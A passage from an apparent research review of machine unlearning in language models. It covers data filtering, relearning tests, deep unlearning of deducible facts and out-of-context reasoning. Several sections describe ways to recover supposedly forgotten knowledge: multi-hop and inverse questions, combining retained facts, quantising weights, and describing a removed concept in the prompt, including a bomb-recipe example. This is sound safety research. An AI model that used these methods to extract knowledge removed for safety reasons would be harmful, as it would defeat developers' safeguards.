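In a relearning test, the RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as a model that had never lost its biology knowledge. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the one with masking both needed 92 million. The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data. This is strong evidence that deleting the reserved weights removed most of the knowledge rather than just suppressing it.

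Attempts to separate facts from skills after training, such as the curvature edit on OLMo, found that the two overlapped. Shilov and colleagues show that training can instead put a whole subject in its own part of a network, at least in small models. But they separated biology from other subjects, not facts from reasoning. The weights reserved for biology presumably held whatever was specific to it, including any reasoning the model had learned only from biology articles. The study measured only how well the models predicted text, so it can't show how much reasoning survived. Shilov and colleagues expect that their models could use biology supplied in a prompt, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* could, but they did not test this.

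### What happens to neighbouring subjects

Removing biology made the Wikipedia model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even with the weak filter, which left articles on those subjects in the data. The model got slightly better at culture, history and geography because it spent more of its training on them. Rathi and Radford also found a small drop in biology when they removed medicine. These results suggest that removing a subject does the most harm to closely related subjects and little or none to others.

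Neither study shows what kind of ability the models lost in neighbouring subjects. A model that has never read about proteins will predict some chemistry articles badly because it doesn't know the names, even if it can balance an equation as well as a model that has. Biology text might also teach a model to reason about cause and effect in complicated systems, so a model trained without it might reason less well about medicine. Either missing knowledge or weaker reasoning would raise the loss on medical text and lower an exam score. Testing the models on medical problems that supply all the necessary biology would help to tell the two apart.

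The subjects were also convenient. Spanish and medicine have distinctive vocabularies, so a classifier can find them more easily. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia training text, probably far more than weapons-related material does in a typical collection. The steps of a dangerous procedure may each look harmless, and a filter could remove them only by also removing much ordinary chemistry.

Results may also change with scale. The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues say their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a capability from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt.

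### Models that keep facts in a database

Filtering removes a subject's facts together with any skills its documents taught. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep the documents and leave out only the facts. Their limited memory language models look facts up in an outside database while generating text.

An annotating model first went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and extracted 54.6 million facts. It turned a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, into a lookup with his name, the relation "birth date" and the answer. The training text then contained the lookup, the answer, and the original sentence. The loss leaves out the answers that the database returns:

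loss = −(sum of log p(token | preceding text) over all tokens except the returned answers)

The model therefore gets practice in looking up Napoleon's birth date but no direct practice in recalling it. The date still appears in the next sentence, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup, so memorising it helps little. Copying from lookups also gives the model constant practice in using supplied facts.

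The largest model, which has 382 million parameters, correctly completed 58.1% of a set of factual statements with the database switched on. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 52.0%. With the database switched off, the first model's score fell to 38.5%, so many facts had stayed out of its weights, but probably not all. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses, since a typical item asks for the occupation of a named Indian man, and a response counts as correct if the right word is among the first five.

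Zhao and colleagues found no loss of general ability. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the same model averaged 37.8% and the ordinary model 37.7%. However, guessing would give 30.7%, so neither model had much ability to lose. They leave complex reasoning as an open question, and their current design does not cover questions that require several linked facts.

A developer can make such a system forget a fact just by deleting its entry. On TOFU, deleting the entries for ten invented authors met the benchmark's standard for forgetting without lowering the model's utility score. But this may not be complete unlearning by the retraining definition, because the model still trained on the sentences around the deleted facts, and anything else it learned from them stays in its weights. Deleting entries therefore suits a developer who wants to remove a fact and keep the skill,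 but not one who has to remove both. *Co-LMLM (2026)*, a later version, stores passages of factual text instead of fixed name-and-relation entries, which could extend the approach to facts that don't fit that format.

Knowing fewer facts may even help a model use the facts it is given. *Knowledgeless Language Models (2026)* removed cues to particular people, places and other entities from the training text. The resulting models answered questions from a supplied text better than ordinary ones. At 1.7 billion parameters, their advantage in detecting statements that a text did not support reached 10.4 percentage points. *Search From the Start (2026)* found that models trained to search from the beginning adjusted their answers more readily to supplied evidence, even when it contradicted facts they had seen in training. This is probably because memorised answers compete with the text in the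 prompt, so a model with fewer of them follows the text more closely. It could also make the model easier to mislead when the text is wrong.

These results concern reading and checking facts. *HRM-Text (2026)* offers some evidence about mathematics. Its model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, with a limited share of factual material, and still did well on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, so broad factual knowledge is not necessary for solving such problems. But the model also has an unusual recurrent design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and much of its training text was worked tasks. Without an otherwise identical model trained on more facts, the experiment can't show whether the missing facts improved its reasoning, worsened it or had no effect.

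## Can a forgotten fact be deduced from the facts that remain?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biology they had never learned if the prompt supplied the missing text. Sometimes a model doesn't need that text, because it still has other facts that imply the missing one.

Suppose a model stores three facts about an invented family: Wyatt's father is Xavier, Camila's husband is Xavier, and Camila's child is Wyatt. A developer deletes the third fact. Anyone who gets the other two out of the model can still infer that Camila's child is Wyatt. This is a good guess but not a certainty, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.

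### Facts, rules and deep unlearning

The family comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, who turned the problem into a definition. They write each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt). A rule states that certain triples together imply another. The rule in this example is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

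where X, Y and Z can be any people. Let K be the set of facts that the model has and R the set of rules. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it when someone applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. Suppose that a developer wants to remove a fact k, and that the method they use removes a set of facts U. The method deeply unlearns k if

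k is not in Ω(K − U, R)

If the method removes k but the remaining facts still imply it, Wu and colleagues call the result superficial unlearning.

A developer would also like to remove as few other facts as possible. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of k, while removing only some of them would not. The family has two such sets, and there is no logical reason to prefer either. One contains the conclusion and the fact about Wyatt's father, and the other contains the conclusion and the fact about Camila's husband.

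Because there can be several minimal sets, Wu and colleagues compare U with the one it covers best, which they call U*:

recall = (number of facts in both U and U*) ÷ (number of facts in U*)

accuracy = (number of facts outside U* that the model still has) ÷ (number of facts outside U*)

With only these three facts and this one rule, the scores are:

| Facts deleted | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
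| The conclusion only | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| The conclusion and one premise | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| All three facts | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |

Recall can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, but the fact is still deducible at any value below 1. A deletion that blocks every deduction must include at least one whole minimal set, which makes recall 1.

The measured recall can be slightly too low because finding the best-matching set is too slow in general, so Wu and colleagues search for a sample of sets instead. To build each set, they find every combination of facts that implies the target and randomly mark one fact from each combination for deletion. They do the same for each marked fact, since it may be deducible too, and then unmark any fact that doesn't need to be deleted. Repeating this with different random choices produced between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts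 in their data.

Deep unlearning can require removing more than retraining without the forget set does. Suppose the forget set is a single sentence naming Camila's child. The reference model still trains on who Wyatt's father is and whom Camila married, so the fact remains deducible from what it has learned. To unlearn the fact deeply, the developer would also have to remove one of those two facts, even though neither is in the forget set. Deep unlearning is therefore better suited to keeping a fact secret than to undoing a document's influence.

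### A test on an invented family

Wu and colleagues wanted to test this on real facts, but found public collections too incomplete. In some cases, a collection listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. So they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules. Some rules are only roughly true of real families, such as one that counts a child's husband or wife as another child.

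The researchers fine-tuned four language models on all the facts, then tried to delete 55 family relations, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and two methods that begin by overtraining a copy of the model on the unwanted fact. The task vector method then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the change that overtraining made in the copy. The Who's Harry Potter method does not change the original weights, but lowers the probability of words that the copy is more likely to produce. The table shows the average accuracy when recall was at least 0.8.

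| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

To forget one relation, every combination lost more than 20% of the facts it should have kept. When the researchers capped the loss at 20%, the best average recall was 0.75, so the methods usually left the relation deducible. The 0.8 threshold is lenient, since only a recall of 1 blocks every deduction.

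Gradient ascent could delete the relation with little other damage, so the hard part was removing its premises. That isn't surprising, because the researchers gave each method only the target, not the facts that implied it. The methods removed premises mainly by damaging whatever was close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, more than 80% of the biographical facts survived at this level of recall, but only about 60% of the other family relations did.

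### Deduction by an outsider

Recall measures what someone could deduce from the facts a model still has, but not whether the model would deduce the answer itself when asked who Camila's child is. An attacker can ask about the father and the husband separately and combine the answers, even if the model never combines them.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this kind of attack on real facts, using another language model as the outside reasoner. They began with 200 facts that each of two models knew, taken from a large collection built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts, looking for chains of up to three steps between the two ends of the forgotten one. They gave the facts that the model still affirmed with enough confidence to OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how well they supported the forgotten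 fact. It was told to use nothing else it knew. The effectiveness of unlearning is then

average of (rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before

In most settings, this score was at least 20% lower than when the judge considered only the model's confidence in the forgotten fact. For example, NPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.39 on the fact alone and 0.24 with related facts included.

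Some of these inferences are weak. After unlearning, one model had much lower confidence that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The judge could still infer this from the retained facts that the firm was known for its connection to Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The inference is a plausible guess, not a deduction, since a property company can hire different architects for different buildings. Such a guess may still be enough to harm someone's privacy, and fixed rules like those of Wu and colleagues would miss it.

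The score also depends on how lenient the judge is. In a check of 50 cases, the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of three PhD students. Some disagreements arose because the judge missed an inference that took several steps, and others because the students lost track of the 50 to 100 related facts.

### Questions that take several steps

Researchers often test the model's own reasoning with multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. *Breaking Chains* (2024), an early study of such questions in unlearning, proposed splitting each question into simpler ones and using a threshold on the model's uncertainty to decide which answers to block.

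Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generated multi-hop questions automatically. Before unlearning, they asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about a person, then about the people and things mentioned in its answers, and built a map of what it knew. For Stephen King, a one-step question might be "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and a two-step question "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" They then tested 12 unlearning methods.

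| Steps in the question | Correct before unlearning | Correct after unlearning (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6% | 20.1% |
| Two | 97.2% | 27.0% |
| Three | 84.1% | 33.9% |

The original model did worst on three-step questions, yet these revealed the most remaining knowledge after unlearning. This is strong evidence that a test with only direct questions overstates forgetting, but it is not evidence that the models deduced a forgotten fact. Unlike in the family example, the forgotten fact here is a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. A model would normally connect Jack Torrance to Stephen King through *The Shining*, and the link from that book to King is what it was meant to forget. If it answers correctly, either that link is still in its weights or it has a separate, direct association between Torrance and King.

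Shah and colleagues also looked at which layers the original model used to find its answers. For direct questions, it usually identified the author in the middle layers. For two-step questions, it identified the book in the first 11 layers and the author later. They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the route used for direct questions and leaves other routes intact. Prompting the models to solve two-step questions one step at a time made almost no difference, but using another name for the book or character that links the two steps raised the average from 27.0% to 29.4%.

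*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), released in March, is a similar benchmark with facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday associations such as what a tool is for. The models unlearn from direct questions only. The tests add rewordings, multi-hop questions and inverse questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. The forgetting score is 1 minus ROUGE-L, so it is 1 when the reply has no words in common with the correct answer.

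Dahal and colleagues also introduced a method, NEDS, which combines NPO with training that preserves about ten related facts:

loss = NPO loss on the target + λ × loss on related facts

The table gives results for the Wikidata facts. The last column is the ordinary ROUGE-L score on other facts, where higher is better.

| Model | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
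| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Models leaked the most forgotten information when asked inverse questions. This fits the finding that models learn "A is B" and "B is A" separately, so deleting one may leave the other in place.

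Forgotten facts may still be deducible after NEDS, even though it has perfect multi-hop scores. NEDS trains the model to keep facts close to the target, including some that deep unlearning would delete. If those facts imply the target, an outsider can still deduce it from them. A score of 1 is also hard to interpret without a reference model. The score for other facts rose above its original level in three of the four cases, so it probably reflects changes in how the model words its answers as well as in what it knows.

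### Other forms of inference

Most multi-hop questions follow a chain from one fact to the next. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, tested six forms of inference on three models. They define

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

Here are the results for three methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where RMU is representation misdirection.

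| What the question requires | Gradient ascent | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72% | 59% | 22% |
| Following a chain of facts | 83% | 64% | 33% |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 77% | 53% | 7% |
| Recognising a thing under another name | 69% | 40% | 82% |
| Combining several conditions | 75% | 69% | 88% |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 33% | 35% | 81% |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 89% | 28% | 11% |

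The task vector method removed about 60% of the model's ability to answer direct questions and chains, but less than half as much of its ability to reason back from a false consequence. A developer who tested only with direct questions and chains would therefore overestimate how much the method had removed. RMU had different weak points, so no single form of question is enough to test every method. Another method, attention shifting, even raised the Llama's accuracy on questions that apply a general rule by 55%.

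Unlike in Shah and colleagues' averages, chains did not consistently reveal more than direct questions. Forget quality was higher for chains than for direct questions in 8 of the 18 combinations of six methods and three models. The studies used different models, facts and methods, so the safest conclusion is that the form of a question affects how much a model reveals, not that longer questions always reveal more.

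A model may answer some questions correctly without remembering the forgotten fact. If a question names three possibilities and rules out two, the model can find the third from the question itself. If asked on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, it might guess Europe from his name, without remembering that he was a citizen of France. Without a reference model, forget quality cannot show how much of the leakage is guessing.

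There is better evidence that much of the knowledge had only been suppressed. After gradient ascent, Qian and colleagues stored the Llama model's weights at lower precision, which adds no information. This brought back 86% of the direct answers and 89% of the multi-hop answers that had seemed forgotten.

None of these tests isolates a model's ability to deduce a forgotten conclusion for itself. A clean test would use a fact like Camila's child. The tester would train one model on the premises without stating the conclusion, then ask it for the conclusion. If it answers correctly more often than a model without the premises, it must be using them. If an unlearned model does better still, it probably kept something of the original fact. The tester would also run the test with and without a reasoning trace, because Maccoby and Wang count information that a model reconstructs in its trace as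 a failure of unlearning.

### Which other facts to give up

Logicians have studied the same choice between premises. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out a theory of how a rational person should change their beliefs. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) explains that contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite, should preserve as many of the other beliefs as possible. But logical rules alone often can't determine which beliefs to give up, a problem that *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) addresses. One solution is to rank beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how reluctant the person is to give each one up. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) describes how such a ranking determines which beliefs are kept. If the belief about Camila's marriage is more entrenched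 than the belief about Wyatt's parentage, the person gives up the one about Wyatt's parentage.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DUMIC, a three-stage unlearning method that uses the model's own confidence as a ranking of this kind.

1. **Search.** The software asks the model what it knows about the subject of the target fact, then about the people and things it names, looking for chains that lead to the other end of the fact. It also reads names from the model's intermediate layers that do not appear in its replies.
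2. **Select.** Another language model discards chains that do not support the target. The software then discards chains containing facts that the model does not confidently know.
3. **Sever.** The software chooses the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost, where the cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it. An existing unlearning method then removes these facts along with the target.

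Computer scientists call the choice in the last stage a minimum cut. If a model's confidence were 0.9 for Camila's marriage and 0.6 for Wyatt's parentage, the minimum cut would delete the fact of Wyatt's parentage.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, for example, may still know that Arthur is the father of both. The researchers chose as targets the 100 facts with the most supporting chains and compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with only the facts in the cut.

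The main score measures how far each chain has weakened. A chain's strength depends on the fact the model is least confident about, and the chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The table shows results for NPO with a retain term. Big-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and forget set | Weakening of chains | Answers on nearby facts unchanged | Big-Bench Hard |
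|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, original | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Targets only | 55.5% | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| All supporting facts | 94.7% | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Minimum cut | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma4-31B, original | 0% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Targets only | 38.7% | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| All supporting facts | 99.9% | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Minimum cut | 58.3% | 84.4% | 74.4% |

For the Qwen model, the cut broke nearly as many chains as deleting every supporting fact, did far less damage nearby and left reasoning almost unchanged. So a fact can be made much harder to deduce without much loss of general reasoning. The Gemma results are much less encouraging, probably in part because a cut can block only the chains that the search finds. The search found 1,376 valid chains in the Gemma model, fewer than half of the 2,794 that the researchers found with a full map of the novels. For the Qwen model, it found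 82% as many as they found with the full map.

DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On the Qwen model, its average score across five unlearning methods fell from 99% for 50 targets to 92% for 100 and 73% for 200.

The most thorough deletions could severely damage the model. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent on every supporting fact, the Gemma model's score on Big-Bench Hard fell from 81.4% to zero, but its MMLU score fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%. As with the reasoning models that had to forget biology, testing only on MMLU would have missed the collapse.

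DUMIC looks for chains that run from one end of a fact to the other, so it could miss a deduction by elimination, in which the remaining facts rule out every other candidate. The model's confidence is an imperfect guide to what is worth keeping, because it may be high for trivia and low for something important. The main score also cannot distinguish removal from suppression.

The same idea can extend to mathematics. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a theorem together with every intermediate result that implies it.

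### When the building blocks have to stay

A developer can remove a family relation from a model because little else depends on it. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that the premises behind dangerous knowledge are often too useful to delete. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can derive from them. In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped thing that gallops.

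Suppose a developer removes everything a model knows about tigers. The model keeps the concepts "big" and "striped" because it still needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, under any name, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They point out that it works even against exact unlearning, because a model that never saw a tiger could follow the description just as well. A model with no concept of a bomb might likewise derive a recipe for one if it still knew enough chemistry and a user described a substance with the right properties. They conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, no matter what they remove from its weights.

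The paper contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues' results support part of its argument. They filtered the training data, which is about as close to exact unlearning as anyone has come at that scale, and their models could still use information that a user gave them.

The argument does not apply to facts that cannot be derived from other facts, such as a stranger's phone number. When Deeb and Roger trained a model on the birth years of some invented people, it did little better than chance at predicting the birth years of the others. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their argument, though a private fact can follow from other private facts, as in the example of Camila's family.

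For dangerous knowledge, the effect of unlearning depends largely on what the user has to supply. Unlearning has removed most of the model's help if a user must first supply most of a weapon's design, but very little if they need to name only the properties they want and the model can work out the rest. The tiger example is like the first case, because someone who describes a tiger to the model already knows what a tiger is. The bomb example is like the second, so the paper's argument is much more worrying for the bomb.

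A model may also fail to deduce a conclusion that follows from facts it has, because the deduction may take many steps, any of which could go wrong. Deleting the conclusion would then make the model less useful to an attacker, at least until models became reliable enough to complete all the steps. Shumailov and colleagues' claim that unlearning is not sufficient doesn't imply that it achieves nothing.

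Whether a model must keep the facts from which a forgotten one can be deduced depends partly on how much other ability its developer is willing to lose. Rathi and Radford removed so much medical vocabulary from their training data that the models usually misused medical words even when a question introduced them. A developer who accepted a similar loss in chemistry could make a forgotten fact harder to deduce, but few developers would accept it.

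Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that filters have weaknesses too. A user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, and can learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

Their argument also shows a limit of deep unlearning, which covers only the facts and rules on the developer's list. Suppose the developer has deleted the facts that Wyatt is Camila's child and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, but kept the fact that Camila is married to Xavier. A user can learn that Xavier is Wyatt's father from a public record, which the developer can't delete, then ask the model who Xavier's wife is and deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

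## Can a model rediscover a result that its training data never stated?

A model can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child from two stored facts and a familiar rule. Other missing results are harder to infer. The evidence may be spread across thousands of documents, none of which states the conclusion, or the result may depend on an idea that nobody has written down. A developer who removes such a result but keeps the related material needs to know whether a model can still work it out.

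### Hidden facts behind scattered hints

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning, none of which appears in the prompt or the reply. For example, if a user asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and demands an immediate answer, a model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally, her birth in 1989 and that year's prize. In other cases, part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict many separate examples.

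Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the second kind in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 km away. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. No single statement identified the city, but three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on a globe.

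Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time. When asked what people eat there, it gave the correct food a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries.

In another task, the model saw individual input-output pairs from 19 functions with meaningless names. It could then write definitions for most of the simple ones, and in a further test it could also define unusual functions such as x + 883. A third task used biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples could have revealed the answer. The models' accuracy was low, but the probabilities they gave were enough to sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned models by the coin they had trained on.

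Putting up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning, and failed almost completely for the cities and the coins. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably inferred the hidden facts during fine-tuning rather than working them out from remembered examples when asked.

These conditions favoured the model, which had thousands of uniform examples for each hidden fact and usually a label to attach the fact to. When the researchers left out the labels and trained it on a mixture of two unnamed functions, it identified them poorly, though better than the baseline. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, because that would take much more complex reasoning.

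Ordinary training data can contain scattered hints too. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes how CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on Creative Commons photographs, drew SpongeBob's yellow skin, two front teeth and white shirt with a tie. The training photographs for its main network included no copyrighted pictures of him, but the paper suggests that some of the photographs contained features of the character. If those photographs showed toys or costumes, though, they were closer to copies of SpongeBob than to scattered hints.

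### When silent inference works

GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, including roughly how far it is from other cities. It lacked only the link between Paris and the code name. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence that fine-tuning supplies little more than such a link. They trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on several of these tasks and measured what the training added to its hidden representations:

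new representation = old representation + v

The vector v pointed in nearly the same direction whatever text the model was reading. Training such a vector directly also produced the same kind of inference. The researchers hypothesize that the model already represents the hidden concept, and that fine-tuning pushes it towards that concept, after which it uses its existing circuits to answer the questions. In a model trained to choose safe options, the vector favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors for cities and functions had no readable meaning of this kind, so the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker there.

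If the hypothesis is right, a model could use hints to recover the link between a name and a familiar concept if a developer had removed only that link, but hints would not work if the developer had removed the concept itself, because the model would no longer have the concept to connect them to.

The inference is also fragile. Gemma almost entirely failed to identify the cities and functions when the researchers fine-tuned all of its layers, but it often succeeded when they trained a single well-chosen layer. They suspect that changing all the layers made the model fit its training examples too closely.

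Models also struggle to combine two separate facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. A model's lower layers correctly work out the intermediate item, which in the Nobel example would be 1989, but its upper layers have mostly learned to turn such items into answers rather than reason further with them. In that paper's experiments, models succeeded when the second step followed the training distribution and always failed when it did not.

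More capable models do better on short chains of facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three steps. When they had to recall the facts, they got 37% to 64% right at two steps and at most 12% at four or more, although they knew every fact in the chain. A model can therefore know all the premises needed to infer a removed fact and still fail to infer it without written reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* trained models on simple comparisons such as a < b and b < c, then asked whether a < c. The models mostly beat chance but were not consistent.

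Larger models do not necessarily infer more. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, but the two models may differ in more than size. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studied how models extend a property from some members of a category to others. It found that, given a fixed amount of new data, larger models recalled more but generalised less, and that longer original training helped models generalise.

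Silent inference can also produce falsehoods. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that models draw conclusions by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are related. A model that has read about several dentists from one town might conclude that the next person from there is also a dentist. Testers therefore need a way to distinguish a recovered fact from a lucky association.

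### Removing a theorem to see whether it returns

Mathematics and programming allow such a check, because software can verify the answer. Robert Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* proposes using these checks to find out whether language models can discover anything or only retrieve what they have read. The test would have four steps.

1. Choose a result T and list its "forget-closure". This contains every statement and proof of T, every paraphrase, the lemmas (intermediate results) that lead to it, and any chain of facts from which a model could reconstruct it.
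2. Make the model unlearn the whole list, then look for leaks with multi-step questions, probes and brief retraining.
3. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive T.
4. Check the result automatically. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts only valid formal proofs, can check a theorem, and a hidden set of test cases can check an algorithm.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without rereading any of the text. Suppose it is searching for "ananas" and has matched "anana", but the next letter is "n" instead of "s". The last three letters matched, "ana", are also the first three letters of the word, so the search can continue from the word's fourth letter. A table called the prefix function, computed in advance, records how many matched letters the algorithm can keep after a mismatch at each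 position in the word.

Yang suggests that the model might reach the algorithm by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the algorithm's central idea, so it belongs on the list of things to forget. The list would also have to include other fast ways to search a text, since any correct program that is fast enough would pass the test cases. Taken literally, the closure has no natural limit, because the axioms imply the theorem. Yang exempts the axioms, but someone still has to decide how much of the mathematics between them and the theorem to remove.

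Yang reports no experiment, and a result from today's unlearning methods would be hard to interpret. If the model succeeded, it might have used knowledge that was only suppressed. If it failed, unlearning might have damaged its reasoning, as gradient ascent did when it reduced a Gemma model's score on difficult reasoning tasks to zero. A tester could check for such damage by also giving the model an unfamiliar theorem of similar difficulty before and after unlearning.

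### Models trained on old text

Training a model only on text from before a discovery avoids both problems, because the model has nothing to unlearn. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of this test, which would give an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and check whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The largest attempt described so far is much more modest. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. To test whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program, they gave pairs of old and modern models of various sizes a few example Python programs, followed by a new problem. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

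The historical models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoder, and did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, a one-character change could also be luck.

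The modern twin scored higher on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so a model can evidently learn these skills without knowing anything about the past century.

Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test. Hla took GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, and gave it the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Selecting these observations already gave the model considerable help, because only someone who knows the answer can pick out the few that turned out to matter. GPT-1900 is also weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other historical models, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, on three multiple-choice tests where guessing would score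 about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

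The two ARC tests cover school science, so the older models lose some points because they lack later facts. Even so, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder test. If such a model wrote an apt sentence about light or gravity, that would be poor evidence that it had reasoned its way to a discovery, particularly if someone had picked the sentence from many replies.

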